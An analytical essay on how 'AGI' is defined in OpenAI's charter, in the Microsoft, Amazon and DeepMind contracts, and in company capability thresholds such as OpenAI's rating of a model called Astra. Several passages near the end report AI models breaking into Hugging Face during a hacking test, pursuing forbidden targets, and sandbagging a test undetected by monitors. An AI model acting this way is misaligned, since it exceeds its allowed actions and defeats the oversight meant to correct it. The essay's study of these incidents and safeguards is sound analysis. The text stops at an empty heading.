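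A better definition of AGI would not have helped with that choice either, because the disagreement was about who should control the technology and who should profit from it. The critics are right that directors have a great deal of freedom, but most of that freedom comes from the words "ensure" and "benefits".

The definition matters more when directors decide how urgently to act. The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly 0.025 percent of that value, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The restructuring was only two months old by then, and in March 2026 the Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain still considers this slow, given that Altman expected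 OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Saving the money could be wise if AGI is decades away, but if it is months away, much of the preparation has to happen now. And if the definition of AGI already covers ChatGPT, directors could claim that signing up customers fulfills the mission.

That last reading would make the mission nearly meaningless. Not For Private Gain gives the example of a 2025 policy submission in which OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that AI benefits everyone as it advances, and said it was building AI to help people solve hard problems. Almost any software company could make the same claim. The directors who would have to reject such a reading also have reasons to favor it. By October 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board, all except Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.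 The Foundation will also receive additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the Foundation to prefer speed to caution.

Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* proposes that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation explain in more detail what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit all of humanity. The certificate is public and hard to change, so directors could not quietly revise the explanation. The proposal is most attractive for defining "benefit". For example, OpenAI could commit to publishing its reasons whenever it releases a model against the advice of its own safety staff, which would make sense under any definition of AGI. A detailed definition of AGI itself, however, might become obsolete.

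California requires OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission, and the first was due in late 2026. A simpler way to deal with the word would be for the company to state in each report what it currently means by AGI and explain any change since the year before. Its directors could still reinterpret the word as the technology develops, but the attorneys general would be able to see each change.

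## The Microsoft–OpenAI agreement and other contracts that turn on AGI

OpenAI's directors can change their minds about what AGI means for the company's purpose without having to pay anyone, but they have less freedom under a contract, because the other party has paid for its rights. From 2019 until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The two companies set that condition in three different ways before they dropped it.

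### The contract of 2019

In July 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company to get it. It announced that it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft would help pay for the research that led to AGI, but the licence would not cover AGI itself.

The contract's definition of AGI became public only in May 2026, when the 36-page agreement was entered as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, quote it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter definition with "systems" changed to "a system".

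That change could have mattered in court. Suppose OpenAI had one model that outperformed lawyers, another that outperformed radiologists, and so on for most paid work. Together, the models would count as AGI on a natural reading of the Charter, but no single model would meet the contract's definition. OpenAI's lawyers could have replied that a system can consist of many models working together.

Otherwise the contract had the same problems as the Charter, including the doubt over whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages. The definition also doesn't specify what evidence OpenAI would need. OpenAI avoided this problem by keeping the decision for itself. Fortune (2024) quotes OpenAI's account of its structure, under which "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms don't apply to AGI.

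Whether this arrangement was sensible depends on the clause's purpose. According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, the clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of AGI. For that purpose, it is reasonable to let the board of a nonprofit with a duty to humanity decide, and Microsoft would be a poor choice. But the same power also let OpenAI leave the contract or demand better terms. Microsoft would have had no easy way to tell whether a declaration came from directors who wanted to protect the public or executives who wanted a cheaper deal, since both would have declared the same thing.

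Microsoft could object only by suing, according to Steven Levy's 2025 WIRED column, *Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI Fight Is Bigger Than a Contract*. A judge would then have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means, with billions of dollars at stake.

### Sufficient AGI

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, and the new contract added a test called "sufficient AGI", which the companies didn't publish. In a passage Willison quotes, The Information cited documents that OpenAI gave to investors and reported that, to pass, OpenAI's systems would need "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

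The $100 billion is therefore the total OpenAI owed people, not an estimate of what general intelligence would earn. Microsoft was probably owed a large part of it. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on a cumulative investment of $13 billion, according to trial testimony reported by GeekWire. If the $100 billion and $92 billion figures refer to the same entitlements, Microsoft's rights would lapse only once the technology was good enough to return about seven times its investment.

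Levy stresses that OpenAI would only have had to provide evidence that its models could earn the money, not actually earn it. OpenAI would have needed Microsoft to accept the evidence, but Microsoft could not have refused unreasonably, and a court might have settled any dispute. Whether the test required evidence or actual earnings makes a big difference to when OpenAI could have met it. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as a requirement to generate the returns, and concludes that OpenAI might take many years to meet it because the company was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

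That conclusion is right if the test is actual profits. If OpenAI made $10 billion in 2029 and doubled its profit every year, its total profit would reach $70 billion by the end of 2031 and pass $100 billion in 2032. But OpenAI could have passed a test of the ability to earn profits while still losing money, if its evidence convinced Microsoft or a judge.

The evidence would presumably have been a business forecast. Suppose OpenAI had forecast that a new model would earn $10 billion a year for ten years, for a total of $100 billion. If a competitor then released a similar model and OpenAI's profits halved from the fourth year onward, the total would fall to $65 billion, and the model would no longer be sufficient AGI even though its capabilities hadn't changed.

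The test was therefore harder to check than its dollar figure makes it look, because an auditor can confirm last year's profits but not the profits a model could make. It was still better than the Charter definition, because companies routinely forecast profits to value businesses, and their finance departments know how to argue about prices, costs and customers. They have no comparable experience of deciding whether a machine outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

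Basing the test on profit made it easier to check, but not by enough to make up for the relevance it lost. A billion subscribers who each brought in one dollar of profit a month would produce $100 billion in a little over eight years, and the product might be a chatbot that nobody would call AGI. OpenAI's own accounts show that the test could also miss progress. On the forecast that The Decoder cites, OpenAI would lose money again in 2026, the year its systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so a test based on profits earned would have shown no progress.

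### One test or two

WIRED published two accounts of the 2023 contract in the summer of 2025, and they disagree about how it combined the profit test with the Charter definition. *OpenAI's Unreleased AGI Paper Could Complicate Microsoft Negotiations*, from June, describes two separate determinations. OpenAI's board could declare AGI under the Charter definition on its own and cut Microsoft off from the new technology. Sufficient AGI was a further benchmark, which OpenAI could claim only with Microsoft's approval. In Levy's column a few weeks later, the Charter definition and the profit test both had to be met before OpenAI could withhold anything.

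Microsoft's position was far weaker on the June account. If a declaration by the board was enough, OpenAI had little reason to make a profit forecast that Microsoft might reject. But if OpenAI needed both, Microsoft had something close to a veto over any declaration made before the technology looked very profitable.

Levy's version seems somewhat more likely. In the passage that Willison quotes, The Information reported that AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI's systems could generate the profits, which makes the profit test a requirement and not an alternative. It would also be odd for Microsoft to invest $10 billion, negotiate a new safeguard and leave OpenAI a way around it. But the companies kept the contract private, and reports about it conflict on other points too. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed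 by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its commercial terms with Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology.

### What an early declaration was worth

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from a long delay. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If that share applied to revenue of $60 billion a year and ended when AGI was declared, OpenAI would be paying $1 billion a month, and declaring AGI six months earlier would save it $6 billion. The companies would therefore have $1 billion at stake for each month they disagreed about a borderline case.

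The clause also meant that Microsoft was paying for progress toward an event that would hurt it, because each improvement in OpenAI's models made Microsoft's products better but brought the end of its rights closer. In June 2025, OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* described the negotiations as acrimonious, with Microsoft fighting hard to stop OpenAI from limiting Microsoft's access. Goldman's *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (2025) said Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal.

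OpenAI had reasons not to declare AGI, however. Microsoft would probably have sued, and OpenAI wanted Microsoft's support for its restructuring as a public benefit corporation. The possibility of a declaration may have been more useful to OpenAI than an actual declaration, because OpenAI could use it in bargaining without having to prove anything in court.

These incentives made it hard for outsiders to learn much from either company's statements about AGI. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by the summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". Goldman links the change of tone partly to the disappointing launch of GPT-5 that August, while Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, suspects an attempt to avoid regulation. Altman may simply have meant what he said, but throughout this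 period he was renegotiating a contract that used the term, so anything he said about how near or how meaningful AGI was could also affect OpenAI's bargaining position.

### The "Five Levels" paper

In July 2024 OpenAI described its own five-tier scale for progress toward AGI and placed itself close to the second tier. Fortune speculated at the time that the company might still keep its progress quiet and then suddenly announce that it had reached AGI, because it stood to gain so much under the Microsoft contract.

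A detailed public scale would have made such an announcement more awkward. According to WIRED's June report, OpenAI researchers had drafted a paper on the subject, titled "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities" in an early version. OpenAI didn't publish it, and WIRED's sources said that people inside the company had cited the Microsoft negotiations as one reason, because ranking particular models could complicate a later declaration of AGI. OpenAI denied holding the paper back for this reason.

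Someone might understandably have worried that publishing a paper that ranked OpenAI's models would leave the company with fewer options. If the paper had placed its best model on the second of five levels, and its board had declared a slightly better model to be AGI six months later, Microsoft could have cited the paper in a lawsuit challenging that declaration.

The evidence about what happened is weak on both sides. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in denying the story. Companies also drop papers for ordinary reasons, such as poor quality. But the contract gave OpenAI a financial reason not to measure AGI in public, whether or not anyone there acted on it.

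This weakens Levy's best argument for the clause, that it forced people to look for a usable benchmark for AGI. He is partly right. Researchers can disagree about AGI indefinitely, but two companies with a contract eventually need an answer, and that need led to the profit test and later the expert panel. Neither was much use to anyone else, though, because the profit test measured what investors were owed and the panel had no published criteria. The more informative benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI and the ten cognitive domains, came from researchers who had no stake in the contract and were free to publish everything.

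### The panel of October 2025

The October 2025 agreement gave a panel of experts the final decision on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and it changed the consequences of reaching AGI at least as much as it changed who decides. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems, would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights would end at AGI, although OpenAI would make its payments over a longer period.

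The new terms ended any protection the clause may have given the public against the commercial use of AGI. Previously, a declaration of AGI would have kept it out of Microsoft's products. Microsoft could now sell the technology either way, and AGI mainly determined how much OpenAI paid and whether Microsoft had to share its access with others.

Fixed dates also made the definition less important, because they limited how much a bad decision by the panel could shorten Microsoft's research rights. If the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2029, Microsoft would have lost those rights one year early, and the possible loss shrank every year. Another new term avoided the definition almost completely. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to limits based on how much computing power they used, which engineers can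 measure.

The panel was sensible in principle, since companies often send disputes to neutral experts, who can apply even a fairly vague standard. But Microsoft and OpenAI did not disclose who would sit on the panel or how they would choose the members, according to Edwards (2025) in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* adds that they announced no criteria for the panel, and argues that the companies with the most at stake were still making the decision. That goes a bit far, since two parties with opposite interests can choose a fair panel, for instance by naming one expert each and letting those two name a third.

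The choice of experts could easily have decided the result. A panel of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Peter Norvig and Eddy Keming Chen, who think AGI has already arrived, might have approved any recent language model. A panel of Joscha Bach, Ben Goertzel and Toby Walsh might have rejected GPT-6 Astra. The contract's definition would have limited the experts' discretion, but they would still have had plenty in deciding what "most economically valuable work" meant.

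Only OpenAI could start the process, by declaring that it had built AGI. The process protected Microsoft from a premature declaration, but it didn't protect the public if OpenAI built AGI and never declared it. In that case the panel would have had nothing to verify, and Microsoft would have had no reason to complain, because it would have kept its exclusive rights.

Neither company seems to have announced any appointments to the panel. They may have chosen members privately, since they kept the rest of the process private. In a February 2026 joint statement quoted by Willison, they confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged, but two months later they no longer needed a panel.

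### How the two companies replaced the clause

The April 2026 announcement doesn't mention AGI. Under the new terms, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue as before through 2030, up to a total cap, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider.

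Because OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technical progress, Willison inferred that the AGI clause was dead. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company, reached the same conclusion. The inference is strong for the revenue share and the licence, which now have fixed end dates. It is less certain for Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, which the October terms also tied to AGI and which the April announcement leaves out. Greg Brockman said in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, which suggests that the AGI condition on those rights has gone too.

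Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in return for payments that OpenAI could no longer end by declaring AGI. OpenAI got a cap on those payments and the freedom to work with Microsoft's competitors. That freedom was probably the more urgent matter. When OpenAI agreed to a large cloud deal with Amazon in February, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but didn't go to court, according to Directions on Microsoft.

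The new terms are also much easier to apply. With a 20 percent share and the reported cap of $38 billion, the payments stop once OpenAI has taken in $190 billion of revenue or at the end of 2030, whichever comes first. The companies might still disagree about which revenue counts, but accountants regularly settle such disputes.

### One declaration under four sets of terms

Suppose that in January 2027 OpenAI's board declares a new model to be AGI. The model outperforms people at most work done on a computer but can't do physical work. OpenAI has earned nothing from it yet but forecasts total profits of $120 billion. Microsoft thinks that the model isn't AGI and that the forecast is too high. The table shows what would happen if each version of the terms were still in force. The 2023 terms have two rows because WIRED's accounts of them disagree.

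| Terms | Whose agreement OpenAI needs | What happens to Microsoft | How Microsoft can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Nobody's | It gets no rights to the new model but keeps its licence to earlier ones | Sue, and argue that most valuable work includes physical work |
| 2023, if the board's declaration was enough | Nobody's | The same as in 2019 | Sue |
| 2023, if both tests had to be met | Microsoft's, on the profit forecast | It gets the new model unless it accepts the forecast or a court finds its refusal unreasonable | Reject the forecast, with reasons |
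| October 2025 | The expert panel's | If the panel agrees, its exclusive rights, research rights and revenue share end, but it can use the new model through 2032. Otherwise nothing changes | Unpublished |
| April 2026 | Nobody's, because the declaration has no effect | It can use the new model through 2032, and the revenue share continues until 2030 or the cap | It has nothing to object to |

Every row has the same model and evidence, and may have the same definition of AGI. Whether Microsoft loses the model, some money or nothing depends on who decides if AGI has been reached and on the consequences of that decision. The companies spent seven years working on those parts of the clause, and there is no sign that they agreed on a better definition of AGI.

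The October 2025 terms also leave open what counts as a declaration of AGI. If they had still applied in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed users to "the AGI era", Microsoft's lawyers would have had to work out whether he was declaring AGI on the company's behalf or only giving a personal opinion.

### Amazon's hidden milestone

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due by the end of March and about $35 billion to follow. During the negotiations, The Information reported, citing three people, that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public.

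The filings Amazon made after signing confirm half of this. According to GeekWire, Amazon can buy the remaining shares at any time, but must buy them if either of two events occurs. The first is OpenAI notifying Amazon that it has filed confidentially for a public offering. Amazon then has four weeks from the notice or five business days from the public filing, whichever is later. The second is a "Mandatory Funding Event", the definition of which is redacted. Amazon has five business days to pay after that event.

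The Verge and others have speculated that the hidden event is AGI, which the filings neither confirm nor rule out. Altman told the broadcaster CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that he also called AGI a "near-term thing", which would be a good reason to avoid such deals. His statement seems to rule out AGI as the event, but it describes contracts like Microsoft's, in which AGI ended something, whereas in Amazon's deal a milestone would trigger a payment. He may have meant to deny any link with AGI, and the terms may have changed after The Information's report.

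If the milestone were AGI, OpenAI would again have gained from an early declaration. For about two months, until the Microsoft terms changed in April, one verdict could have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and brought in $35 billion from Amazon, which would have put the panel under heavy pressure.

The redacted milestone may still be precise. Amazon can read it even though the public can't, and it might be something as exact as a revenue figure. The rest of the agreement is fairly precise too. Amazon's obligation expires on 31 December 2028, damages can't exceed the unpaid amount, and either company can ask a court to order the other to meet its obligations. The public offering is a particularly good trigger because whether OpenAI has filed the papers is a yes-or-no question.

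### Who would control DeepMind's AGI

An older agreement used AGI to allocate control instead of money. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two companies reportedly signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which Hal Hodson described in *DeepMind and Google: the battle to control artificial intelligence*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843. Under the agreement, a panel called the Ethics Board would take control of the core technology if DeepMind ever created AGI. The company has not named the panel's members.

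This is closer to the original aim of OpenAI's clause, since it would keep the technology out of the parent company's sole control. It would also take effect when Google had the most to lose by honouring it. Someone first has to decide that a system is AGI, and a parent company that wanted to keep control could continue to describe its systems as assistants. OpenAI's safety committee avoids this problem because it can halt any release, whether or not the system counts as AGI.

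### A dispute over a surgical robot

Contracts that pay out on a technical achievement are common outside AI, and even precisely worded ones can end up in court. In 2019 Johnson & Johnson bought the surgical robot maker Auris Health for $3.4 billion. It promised the former shareholders up to $2.35 billion more if the robots met regulatory and sales milestones by set deadlines. Johnson & Johnson missed most of the deadlines and didn't pay, so Fortis Advisors sued on the shareholders' behalf.

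In 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery awarded more than $1 billion in *Fortis Advisors v. Johnson & Johnson*, finding that Johnson & Johnson had broken its promise to try as hard with the Auris surgical robot as it did with its own priority products. The company had made the robot compete against another of its projects and then combined the two programmes. The judge had to assess the company's effort, but did not have to decide what a surgical robot was or whether one had been "achieved", because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) either clears a device or doesn't.

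A clear milestone therefore doesn't remove the incentive to avoid reaching it. Microsoft wanted AGI to come late, and until October 2025 it had the right of first refusal to supply the computing power OpenAI needed to make progress. Nobody has shown that Microsoft used this right to slow OpenAI down, and in June 2024 it allowed OpenAI to buy $10 billion of computing power from Oracle. But if the two had gone to court over a missed AGI date, the court might have spent more time on who supplied which chips, and when, than on what counts as intelligence.

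The case also shows how an exact milestone can go out of date. One payment depended on the FDA clearing the robot through a particular procedure, and the agency later required a different one. The Court of Chancery held that Johnson & Johnson still had to pursue the milestone through the new procedure. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the judgment in 2026 but reversed this part, because the contract named the old procedure and the parties could have allowed for a change. If careful lawyers could not foresee a change of procedure at a regulator they dealt with constantly, it was optimistic to expect a 2019 contract to describe the AI of the 2030s.

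## Specific thresholds as a replacement for AGI

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model was able to break into well-defended computer systems by itself. Nobody had to decide first whether Astra was AGI, and Greg Brockman did not welcome people to the AGI era until nearly four weeks later.

OpenAI had defined that ability in advance as a capability threshold, which is a named, testable ability that a company ties to required safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have thresholds too. These thresholds are the main alternative to AGI for a board that wants a trigger, and they deserve as much suspicion as AGI does.

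### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI sets these thresholds for a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

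A model that reaches the High level needs strong safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, because a model that can hack its way out of a laboratory is dangerous even before release.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them, at every level of severity, without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

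OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that took over the computer when someone opened a single file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

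This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't quite match the definition. OpenAI hasn't said how many systems count as "many", and its examples come from browsers and an operating system. "Many" is as vague as "most" in the Charter definition, but it causes less trouble because an attack either takes over the computer or doesn't, nobody has to decide whether jobs like nursing count, and a sceptic can ask for tests on more systems.

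Under OpenAI's framework, the decision belongs to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. The framework also allows the board's safety committee to review the decision and the board to reverse it. OpenAI announced its conclusions about Astra without naming anyone who reached them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that a named team used to be responsible for such decisions, and that senior people inside the teams that ship the product now are.

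| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's view of Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Paused internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Might be Critical | Kept many Astra tasks paused and its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Still under assessment | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Critical | Judged its safeguards good enough for release |
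| 3 September | Critical | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow |

OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. For everyone else, it trained the model to refuse more requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the attempts and Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop Astra in the middle of a task, and warned customers that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

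The delay was only partly due to the threshold. OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face during testing, and the company says its two-week pause in some training followed that incident. But the threshold did lead OpenAI to act on a suspicion. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that Astra might be Critical, and it announced restrictions the next day. Under the Microsoft contract, doubt about whether a system was AGI would have changed nothing. A rule can work with a fairly vague definition if it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, because borderline cases then get the safeguards.

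It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI continued smaller-scale work throughout. This may have been consistent with the framework, since in early August the company only suspected that Astra was Critical. But outsiders had no standard to check the safeguards against. The 2025 framework lists security controls for High models but none for Critical ones, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, still only promised a revision. OpenAI was therefore working out the standard while preparing the model that had to meet it.

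### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the automated researcher

Anthropic publishes long risk reports that rate how much danger remains from its models. The same week OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Readers can't tell from this which company had the more dangerous model, because the two companies applied different thresholds.

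Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", a different use of "Critical" from OpenAI's. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google lists its levels for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached by Gemini 4 Argon. FutureSearch estimates about a 30 percent chance that Google will report a crossing by late 2027. Forecasters can use a threshold like that, but they are predicting what Google will report, which depends partly on when Google tests and what it publishes.

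OpenAI has also set itself specific research goals. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and admitted that it might fail. These goals are more useful for planning than AGI. A research director can ask which parts of a researcher's job AI still can't do, such as choosing a good experiment, and assign people to work on them. Because the goals have dates, colleagues can also point out when one is late.

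"Intern" and "true" are still vague. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are more exact. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement that takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

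Elapsed time is easy to measure, but it doesn't show what caused a speedup. If OpenAI had doubled its staff and computing power and cut 20 weeks to 10, AI might have contributed nothing. Anthropic tries to compare its pace with the pace it would have had without AI, which is closer to what matters, but the pace without AI can't be observed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks AI has made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

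OpenAI's goals overlap awkwardly with its thresholds. Judging by its name, an intern would fall short of the High level. A full automated researcher would be close to the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If it meets its own schedule, OpenAI has in effect given itself until March 2028 to work out those safeguards, a deadline that nobody could have found in a plan only to "build AGI".

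### How thresholds fail

The company that sets a threshold can usually move it. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in its 2025 revision, on the grounds that it didn't meet the company's criteria for severe harm. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI may do this only if it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor. Those limits are sensible, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

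The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Updating a threshold can be reasonable, because a milestone that stays fixed while the world changes can cause problems, as it did in Johnson & Johnson's dispute over the surgical robot. A change is suspicious if the company makes it after seeing the results. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects laboratories to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

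A list of thresholds also covers only the dangers somebody thought of. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, notes that its three kinds of catastrophe are not a complete list. The Hugging Face break-in is an example of a gap. It happened while agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. OpenAI had mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

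The break-in depended on the agents' tendencies as well as their capabilities. OpenAI later put models in a simulation of that test, with very hard tasks and tempting but forbidden targets nearby. Sol, which OpenAI rates High, went after the forbidden targets in 56 percent of the tests when its safeguards were off. Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical, never did. The more capable model might well be the safer one to leave unsupervised, even though a capability threshold alone would rank it as riskier.

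Astra's good behaviour is hard to verify. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing. OpenAI didn't find that Astra does this without being pushed. Still, the result makes a finding that a model hasn't reached a threshold less reliable than a finding that it has, because a model can hide an ability but can't easily fake one. The framework allows for this by treating any one test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

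Tests also become less useful as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated: models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. If all of a company's models score 98 percent, it can't tell from the test whether the newest one is slightly or enormously better. The same commentary says Anthropic discovered that one of its filters against misuse for chemical and biological weapons had had a gap for eleven months. Even if a company defines a threshold well and correctly judges whether a model has reached it, it can still fail to implement the safeguards the threshold requires.

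Numerical thresholds can also be ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revisit their assumptions when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or when AI systems have substantially automated more than 50 percent of AI research. The second threshold could refer to projects, working hours or budget, which is the same ambiguity as in "most economically valuable work". This does little harm here because crossing the threshold only prompts planners to review their assumptions, but it would matter a great deal if crossing it meant shutting down a laboratory.

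### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

Specific claims are easier to check, but people may still disagree about them. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

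Anthropic's August report made a different claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

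The reason for the low rating matters more than the rating itself, and a director who read only the word "low" would miss it. If the models are safe because of good safeguards, somewhat better models may be safe too, but if they are safe because their abilities are limited, the rating could be wrong for the next release.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples in it that were missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but removed nothing. A reader outside both organisations could not have reached the same conclusion about the monitoring, however carefully Anthropic had defined its terms.

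METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Still, METR and Anthropic did not agree on whether a model had crossed Anthropic's own threshold, even though they had access to much of the same private data.

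That is a weakness, though the dispute is narrower than the one over AGI. METR and Anthropic disagree about how much particular models were speeding up research on a particular date. More data could bring them closer to agreement, which it can't do for people who define AGI differently.

### What a list of abilities leaves out

The best reason to keep a general term is that a system's abilities can be more dangerous together than any of them is alone. Suppose a company tests separately whether a model can find software flaws, work for days without supervision, and pass for a colleague in emails. The model scores just below the threshold on all three. A thief breaking into a bank's computer system needs some of all three abilities, and might prefer this model to one that is excellent at finding flaws but bad at everything else.

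Companies can set thresholds for combinations of abilities, but there are too many to cover. Ten abilities make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. OpenAI's framework does mention one important pair. A model that is good at hacking and can act for a long time without direction might get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine the company's ability to track every other danger. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy as an area for research but sets no separate threshold for it.

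Jurkovic and colleagues relied on a general judgement of this sort when they attributed Anthropic's low risk to the limits of its models. They could not have got that judgement from one score, because it depends on what a model could do with all its abilities, including untested ones, in a real company over a long period.

So there is a good case for assessing the whole system, but a weaker one for calling the result "AGI". The model in the bank example can't do most jobs, and by nearly any definition it isn't AGI. A system could also match a well-educated adult in all ten cognitive domains without being able to do much harm that such an adult couldn't. Although it would take judgement, a board could ask its experts directly whether a system's abilities, taken together, create a danger as serious as the ones on its list.

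### Auditing a definition before adopting it

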